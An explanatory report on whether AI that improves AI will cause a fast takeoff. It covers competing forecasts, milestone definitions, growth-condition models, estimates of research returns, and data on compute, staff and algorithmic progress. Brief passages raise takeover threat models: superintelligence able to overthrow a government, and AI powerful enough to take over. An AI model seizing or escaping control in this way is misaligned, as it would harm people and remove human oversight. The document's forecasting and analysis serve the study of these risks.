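# Will AI that improves AI cause a fast takeoff? How forecasters weigh the drivers against the bottlenecks

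## The two sides and what they forecast

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. It was a theoretical possibility for decades, and became a practical question in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems began to write most of the code at the companies that develop them. Some forecasters expect the process to compress years of AI progress into months, starting within a year or two. Others agree that AI is useful to AI researchers but doubt that progress will speed up so abruptly.

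The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes the passage but concludes more cautiously that there is a feedback loop, and that we could call the result an explosion if the loop makes progress very fast.

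The difference matters because Good's reasoning, including his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. If each new machine is somewhat better at design but the next improvement is much harder to find, each step takes longer than the last, even with machines doing all the work. The steps get shorter if ability grows faster than difficulty.

Much of the present confusion comes from failing to separate the claims that AI helps AI research, that this help is growing, and that the growth sustains itself. Hardly anyone disputes that AI helps. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to which AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. There is also good evidence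 that the help is growing. Anthropic says that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. But Anthropic is reporting on itself, and a share of tasks doesn't measure speed, because a firm can hand over most of its coding to AI and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

Self-sustaining growth is a much stronger claim. It means AI progress would keep accelerating even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. Chan and colleagues think AI systems have not yet reached this threshold but are probably approaching it. Many technologies have helped improve themselves without runaway growth. Better computer chips, for instance, have long powered better tools for designing chips.

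Most of the argument concerns software because it can be improved faster than hardware. Forethought distinguishes three loops. In the first, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods; in the second, it designs better chips; and in the third, AI and robots build more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip design into factories and producing a useful number of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. A software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress from better software alone on a fixed stock of chips, could therefore come soonest and most suddenly. Forethought put the chance that the software loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. It also argued that if the software loop proves too weak, the slower hardware loops could still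 produce an explosion later.

### Timelines, takeoff and milestones

A timeline is an estimate of how long it will take to reach a stated AI milestone. Takeoff is how fast AI improves after it can do most AI research, and a fast takeoff fits years of progress into months. A forecaster can expect an early milestone and a slow takeoff, or the reverse, but in practice the two estimates tend to move together. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, produced takeoffs that ranged from a few months to ones that stalled and needed more computing power to continue. Runs with early milestones also tended to have fast takeoffs, because some of the same assumptions determine how much AI speeds up research before and after the milestone.

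People who quote timelines often have different events in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists six possible events, including the first system with some particular ability, the moment when humans stop taking part in AI research, and human extinction. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) with narrower milestones that have explicit tests.

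| Milestone | In plain words | Test in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Using 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone codes as productively as today's human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Passes the AC test and, using 1% of the computing power, shows research taste equal to a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best |
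| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | In 95% of those jobs, AI is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

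Research taste here means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. The wording for AC is the one the AI Futures Project adopted in its August 2026 update.

A SAR has to be good at AI research, but it doesn't need to know anything about law or medicine. Because AI research produces better AI, Mowshowitz expects a company with a SAR to reach TED-AI quickly. That is a prediction about takeoff, and a sceptic can reject it while accepting that a SAR will arrive early.

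The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong records, uses a more demanding definition of AGI. AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date of AGI depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI. Somebody could consistently expect a SAR within two years and AGI in this sense much later. Even the same forecasters give different answers for neighbouring milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, all think a SAR is likely to arrive in 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

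The wording of a question can alone move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too, yet the answers are 69 years apart, so a single survey median is weak evidence for either side.

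Forecasts also differ in what they assume about deliberate slowdowns. Lifland and colleagues give their dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and since August the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments or companies to intervene may give a later year while agreeing entirely about the technology. Lifland and colleagues urge an industry-wide pause. If companies paused and no SAR appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong, because it assumed no such slowdown, but it would be very hard to check.

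### Proponents and sceptics

Among proponents, the AI Futures Project publishes the most explicit dates. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the group's April 2025 scenario, in which coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The group's members later lengthened their timelines, then returned to 2027 after METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic in November 2026. Tom Davidson of Forethought uses economic models to study the conditions under which the feedback loop would accelerate. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made chatbots such as ChatGPT possible. He later ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now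 sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

The sceptics have less in common. Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft engineer who became a novelist and clean-energy investor, questions whether the public measures of AI progress show an explosion. Nathan Lambert, known for his work on openly released language models, thinks that AI does improve AI research but expects friction in the research process to prevent runaway improvement. Both are arguing about the rate of progress. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has a broader objection, as he has long doubted that language models lead to general intelligence. He dismissed AI 2027 as fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian.

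Christiano is an unusual member of the alarmed side because he was for years the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. The older debate began in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term recursive self-improvement. Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as industry had. Yudkowsky expected human-like AI to become superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Christiano took up the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018 and debated it with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises their exchange.

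As a test, Christiano predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would complete a doubling in four years before it first doubled in one. He reasoned that before anyone builds a powerful technology, someone builds a slightly worse version that is already useful. Yudkowsky replied with two cases where this fails. One was the nuclear bomb, which a country either has or does not have. The other was human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the step to humans led to mathematics and science. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas AI companies do select for useful abilities, so they would not leave an easy tenfold gain for someone to find by chance.

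Yudkowsky argued that growth trends recorded with human researchers would not hold once there were minds that think a million times faster. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it.

Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards, since the world economy would double in four years, growing about 19% a year. When he made that forecast, he already gave a fast takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance. Since then, he has mostly changed his view of how near takeoff is. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he said that fully automated research might overcome diminishing returns and computing bottlenecks (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He added that six months of such research could then yield more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since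 the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In lectures that November, he expected much faster gains within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

He argued partly by analogy with mathematics, where he said AI had brought more advances during October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports that he conceded machine learning is "messier" and faces more compute bottlenecks. This weakens the analogy considerably, because a new training method, unlike a proof, usually has to be checked with a large experiment.

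Christiano has only partly come round to Yudkowsky's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, timing aside, the world Christiano describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016. AI systems that are mediocre at improving AI did come first, as Christiano predicted. His prediction that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one looks less secure. Dwarkesh Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nothing slows development. If that happened and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first.

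### The quantities in dispute

Chan and colleagues give the most useful outline of the disagreement because they describe both the feedback loop and what could stop it. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, along with Davidson and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote the paper to urge governments to prepare, so it is not a neutral survey.

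In this loop, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model writes) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens for runs of up to eight hours, about a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ, though they allow for a factor of ten either way in the estimate.

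The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also measures research by the number of researchers, which is imperfect because twenty million researchers may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same machines. Chan and colleagues also note that mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, however many of them there are.

They group the obstacles under four headings, and the evidence on them is uneven:

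- Diminishing returns: in fields from computer hardware to drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Chan and colleagues think the historical data favour acceleration anyway, but the data are few and the models stylised.
- Computing power and data: new ideas need experiments, and models need something to learn from. The evidence on computing power is mixed. Data may be a lesser problem where a machine can check its own answers, as in coding, than in biology, where feedback is slow and costly.
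- Tasks that resist automation: a few jobs that only people can do might hold up everything else. A theoretical model suggests that fast enough automation could get round this, but nobody has good data on which tasks these will be.
- Slow processes: a training run can last three months or more, however clever the researchers. Here the authors have no direct evidence.

The case for an explosion is strongest on diminishing returns and weaker on the other points. Chan and colleagues conclude that a "coherent pathway" exists, which means they think an explosion is possible, but they don't say when it would happen.

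Sceptics can use the same list with different numbers. One of their arguments, as Mother Jones reported in November 2026, is that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. This concerns how fast the inputs grow and how much past progress came from them rather than from better software. Another argument concerns which tasks AI can take over. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observes that recent training methods reward models for answers that a computer can mark right or wrong. This explains the models' progress in code and mathematics, but that progress does not show that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

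A proponent can grant both points and still expect an explosion, if few tasks still need humans and AI labour grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Both sides' forecasts therefore depend on how fast the inputs to AI research grow, the returns to those inputs, and the size of the bottlenecks. The two sides disagree about these values, and small differences in them can determine whether a burst of progress fades or reinforces itself.

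## When AI improving AI becomes self-sustaining

AI progress sustains itself if research capacity grows faster than the work each further improvement requires. Most economists and forecasters who study this question adapt a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. A two-equation version is enough to derive the condition.

### The growth condition

Let S be software efficiency, roughly the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. S doubles if the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model, or if the model gets better by an amount that is equally useful. Let C be cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that has gone into the software so far. In suitable units, the first equation is

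S = C^r

The exponent r, called the returns to software research, is the number of times S doubles when the total effort, C, doubles once. Doubling C quadruples S if r is 2, but if r is 0.5, C has to quadruple for S to double.

Once AI does all the research, the effort added each month is proportional to S, so the second equation is

dC/dt = kS

where k is a constant. Suppose S has just doubled. To double it again, C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), as it did the last time but from a higher starting point, so the new doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one. There is also twice as much AI labour to supply that effort. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

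Suppose the first doubling takes 3 months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and ten doublings, which multiply S about a thousandfold, take about 19 months. At r = 1, ten doublings take 30 months. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and ten take about 160 months, or more than 13 years. These figures illustrate the formula and aren't a forecast, but they show why people argue over seemingly small differences in r.

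The second equation assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, doubling S doubles only AI's part of the effort. If human and AI effort add up and the number of people stays the same, progress accelerates only when r multiplied by AI's share of the effort is above 1. At r = 1.2, AI would have to supply more than five-sixths of the effort. A loop that is too weak today could therefore become strong enough as AI's share grows, even if r stays the same.

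Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a hypothetical example to illustrate the same race. One AI writes a research paper a month, and the available chips can run twice as many AIs each time efficiency doubles. In one case, the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers, so they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. In the other, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first doubling still takes 2 months, but the second takes 1.5, later ones are even faster, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. By the formula above, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

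No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equations must fail at some point, and a forecaster has to say where. The power law in the first equation is also an assumption. Eth and Davidson defend it partly by analogy with industries such as transistors and solar panels, where for decades each doubling of cumulative production has cut costs by a steady proportion. The analogy gives only indirect support, because those industries learned partly by making more units, which is different from doing research.

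### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe r with AI doing all the research, so Eth and Davidson estimated it from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Their best data came from a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, of the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems to a given standard. Measuring effort by the number of researchers, Epoch reached a central estimate for r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

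Eth and Davidson thought two omissions made these figures too low. The figures reflect reductions in the computing power needed for training, but not most of the new abilities that better software brings or the improvements that developers make after the main training run. Allowing for both, they guessed that r was between about 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly. More chips let researchers run more experiments and discover methods that work only at large scale, and neither would happen on a fixed stock of chips.

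The final range has 1 in the middle, so we can't tell from it whether the loop would accelerate. Headcount is also a crude measure of effort. If the average newcomer to a growing field is less productive than the people already there, effort grew more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than estimated. If much of the improvement in software came from new hardware, r is lower.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, reached a similar position by a different calculation. In early 2025 he estimated a roughly 50% chance that a "software-only singularity", another name for a software intelligence explosion, is feasible. His estimate was for an explosion that adds more than a 500-fold gain above trend in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or roughly five years of algorithmic progress.

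Greenblatt estimated that algorithms for language models were improving three- to fourfold a year, while hardware grew fourfold and useful labour only 1.6-fold. His figure for labour was lower than the growth in headcount because average quality was falling and because extra people working in parallel add less than the same people working faster. The more of the progress labour had caused, rather than hardware, the higher the returns to labour and the more likely that AI labour could sustain an explosion. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives labour 60% of the weight and hardware 40%. With these estimates, AI labour could sustain an explosion, but when he changed the slowdown from 2.5 times to 3, it could not.

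A reader then found a mistake in the method, and Greenblatt accepted the correction. The corrected calculation gave 0.9, where anything above 1 means an explosion. But it assumed that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms only doubles the supply of AI labour. Davidson argued that the supply doubles about twice, because a company can use more efficient algorithms to train a smarter model as well as to run more copies. Greenblatt came to agree, and this would raise the result from 0.9 to about 1.8. The evidence for the larger gain comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, since nobody has published a measurement from a leading AI company. A probability near 50% seems fair, because this one weakly supported number can put the result above or below 1.

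### How far an explosion could go

Even if r starts above 1, progress may slow before it has gone far. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what happens once AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They held computing power fixed and ran the simulation many times, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random from ranges they thought plausible.

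Davidson and Houlden first estimated how much faster software would improve on the day this AI was deployed. It would supply 900 times as much labour, but the speed-up would be smaller because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work and experiments still need chips. Five AI researchers had estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times faster, and a simple economic formula gave 15 times for software. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

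For r, they started from Epoch's figure for image recognition and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
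| Returns get worse by 2030 as software improves | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and most are guesses. Davidson and Houlden therefore let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2. About 60% of that range, measured on a logarithmic scale, is above 1, so their probability that progress will accelerate depends largely on how wide they made the range and where they centred it.

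They also added a quantity, p, for the diminishing returns to using more labour at once. At their median of 0.3, doubling the AI workforce raises the pace of progress by only about 23%. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, a formula that matches the simpler one when p is 1. With p at 0.3, progress speeds up less when r is above 1 and slows down less when r is below 1. In the example with a first doubling of 3 months, ten doublings would take about 26 months instead of 19 at r = 1.2, and about 46 instead of 160 at r = 0.7. The formula also depends on how well labour can replace computing power in research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from data on four AI companies.

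The last quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches the limit of what the same chips can do. Davidson and Houlden estimated this in two stages. First, they supposed that training the first such AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, so software could improve by that much just by matching the brain. Then they listed ways to do better than the brain. People see little data for the number of connections in their heads, for example, and spend only part of the day on focused study. Together, the two stages gave 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of possible improvement, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and that massive uncertainty remains.

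These limits keep the simulation from running to infinity. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a fixed amount with every doubling of software, so that it reaches zero at the limit. If an explosion starts at r = 1.2, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress slows from then on. A more distant limit lets acceleration last longer and go further, so the distance to the limit matters a lot for the more extreme outcomes.

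In their results, there is about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses ten or more. The chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time it took to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to ChatGPT. Compressing ten years into one would require both a limit more than ten orders of magnitude away and an r that stays favourable until progress nears that limit.

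Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so their median eightfold speed-up in software is worth four times the recent overall pace. If that pace held for a year without accelerating, it would deliver four years of progress. The 60% for three years therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up and is not the probability that the loop sustains itself, since r only has to be high enough to stop progress from slowing too soon.

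Davidson and Houlden place themselves between AI 2027 and the skeptics they cite, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden's model gives, by their rough estimate, about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast. They warn against trusting their exact numbers. The model leaves out growth in the number of chips, which makes the forecast too cautious, but it also assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past, which may be too generous.

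### A calibration from September 2026

Estimates of r for a fully automated laboratory don't measure how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to express the condition in quantities that an AI company could measure today. Tom Cunningham of METR led the nine economists. Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), explain in a note with the same title that METR wants to know whether to expect an acceleration because its risk assessments depend on how capable future systems will be.

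In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the strength of the whole, so one weak link can undo two strong ones. After some rearranging, progress sustains itself if the product of three factors is above 1:

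- the return to research, which plays the part of r
- how much AI capabilities rise when algorithms become more efficient
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort were each tripling every year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points if better algorithms raise the score the same way more training compute does.

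They found almost no evidence on the third factor, so they calculated what it would have to be. With a return of 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency must roughly double research effort. Because the first doubling adds only 4.5 points, each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

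To see how far off that was, Cunningham and colleagues looked back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The real figure is probably lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains. Labour is also only one of the inputs to research, so making people four times as productive raises research output by less than four times.

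However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the condition depends on the value of the next point. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight 15%, the total gain would still have been almost fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold. These figures are hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of a point is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of little use to them. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, its models beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger, although none of it measures the elasticity directly.

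The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whom the economists cite, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. "Not yet" is therefore a reasonable reading of the data, but changing one input within the published range could reverse it.

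More capable AI also earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. The 15% threshold leaves out these economic loops. When Cunningham and colleagues include them, the combined feedback can be strong enough to sustain itself even if the software loop alone is too weak. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

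### Why a speed-up is not enough

A speed-up measures how fast progress is compared with some earlier time. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how the pace changes afterwards if staff and chips stay the same. In the two equations at the start of this section, a one-off speed-up changes the constant k but not r.

If a new AI system makes research ten times as fast in the example with r = 0.7, the first doubling of S takes 9 days instead of 3 months. But each doubling still takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so after eight of them, or about eight and a half months, the next doubling takes more than 3 months again and the tenfold speed-up has worn off. S has grown 256-fold by then, so a fizzle can matter a great deal. Greenblatt and Mallen often prefer to ask directly whether a company could build AI powerful enough to take over without first using AI to expand chip production more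 than tenfold. That could happen with or without a self-sustaining loop.

A loop can also be self-sustaining before anyone notices much of a speed-up. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 3 months, the second takes 2.7 months, a difference that would be hard to see in noisy data. Today's pace, whether modest or fast, is therefore only weak evidence about whether an explosion will follow.

Most figures quoted in this debate are speed-ups. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contribute eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes* from July 2026, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. METR's later measurement of the pace of progress at Anthropic is also a speed-up. Even if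 such measurements kept rising, they would not be conclusive evidence that AI improving AI had become self-sustaining, because AI companies keep hiring people and buying chips, which can also accelerate progress.

Even acceleration that does come from the loop may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at some parts of AI development than at others. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use the same amount of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. While that step's computing needs fall rapidly, overall efficiency rises and AI gets better at reducing them further. But even if the step came to need no computing power, the total would only halve, and progress would stall unless AI also learned to improve the other step. Some individual improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses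 half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. Early gains will therefore probably come from the work that AI can speed up most easily, and a forecaster who extrapolates from them may overestimate how long the acceleration will last.

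## How fast the inputs to AI research are growing

Whatever the true value of r, the pace of AI progress also depends on how quickly companies add chips, researchers and AI labour, and on how much more they get out of each chip. Outsiders can check some of these growth rates at least roughly, because companies or journalists publish figures on spending, staff numbers and electrical capacity. Analysts have to infer algorithmic efficiency and the amount of useful work AI does, because outsiders can't observe either, and their estimates of these vary much more.

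### Computing power and money

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. This estimate is for single training runs, and Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025.

A company's total computing power matters more for research, since experiments and AI labour need chips too. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By this estimate, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. The conversion relies on assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using, and other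 companies are harder to assess. Google DeepMind shares chips with the rest of Google, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that it has the equivalent of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100s.

These totals include the chips that serve customers. According to Whitfill and Cunningham, one of the biggest unknowns is how research spending is divided between staff, data, experiments and AI labour. Any estimate of how fast research compute alone is growing is therefore a guess, even in OpenAI's case.

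The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power grew faster than the world total because they took a larger share of it, and their share can't keep growing indefinitely.

Spending has risen at similar rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The large cloud companies, which build many of the data centres, have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that they would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fall short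 of demand. The rent for an H100 chip rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, after a decade in which computing power had become about 30% cheaper each year, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

### Human staff and AI labour

Human staff are the slowest-growing input. Epoch AI estimates from media reports that OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold. Market research firms count roughly twice as many people at OpenAI as Epoch does, so OpenAI's headcount is uncertain.

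The amount of AI labour depends on how many copies of a model are running, how fast they work and how good their work is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on the first. In mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the tenth who used the most were using more than $7,000.

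OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's use of coding agents rising from near zero in February to about $150 a day by June, then climbing steeply from late July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guesses that staff gained access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found from the data that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month. Another year at that rate would bring the median researcher's use to about $2.5 million a day, so the rate mostly reflects people taking up a new tool. It will have to fall towards the growth rate of the AI labour supply.

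The June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* estimates that the number of tokens the world could generate grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. By a newer measure, which includes memory and communication between chips, the capacity of AI hardware to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Tokens from better models are also worth more. The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so token counts understate how fast useful AI labour is growing.

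The quality of the agents' work is the least certain part. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A day of agent time is therefore usually worth less than a day of a researcher's time, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much less.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency increases when better software reduces the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If efficiency triples, a training run that took 90 days takes 30 on the same chips. Whitfill and Cunningham report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year.

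Other estimates range from much lower to much higher. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates 16- to 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects several estimates in between, including his own of tenfold.

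| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | Gundlach |
| Matching GPT-2 at text prediction, 2019–2026 | About 2.6 times | Whitfill and Cunningham |
| Main training run only, 2012–2023 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Epoch AI |
| Mostly the main training run, a 2025 estimate | 6 times (2 to 50) | Epoch AI |
| All training, including later refinement (Ho's guess) | 10 times (2 to 50) | Epoch AI |
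| Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | MIRI |

The estimates vary partly because they use different definitions. MIRI looked at the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which saves a lot of computing power but doesn't help the leader go further. The highest figures therefore probably overstate the gains available to a company at the frontier, which are the ones that matter for a takeoff.

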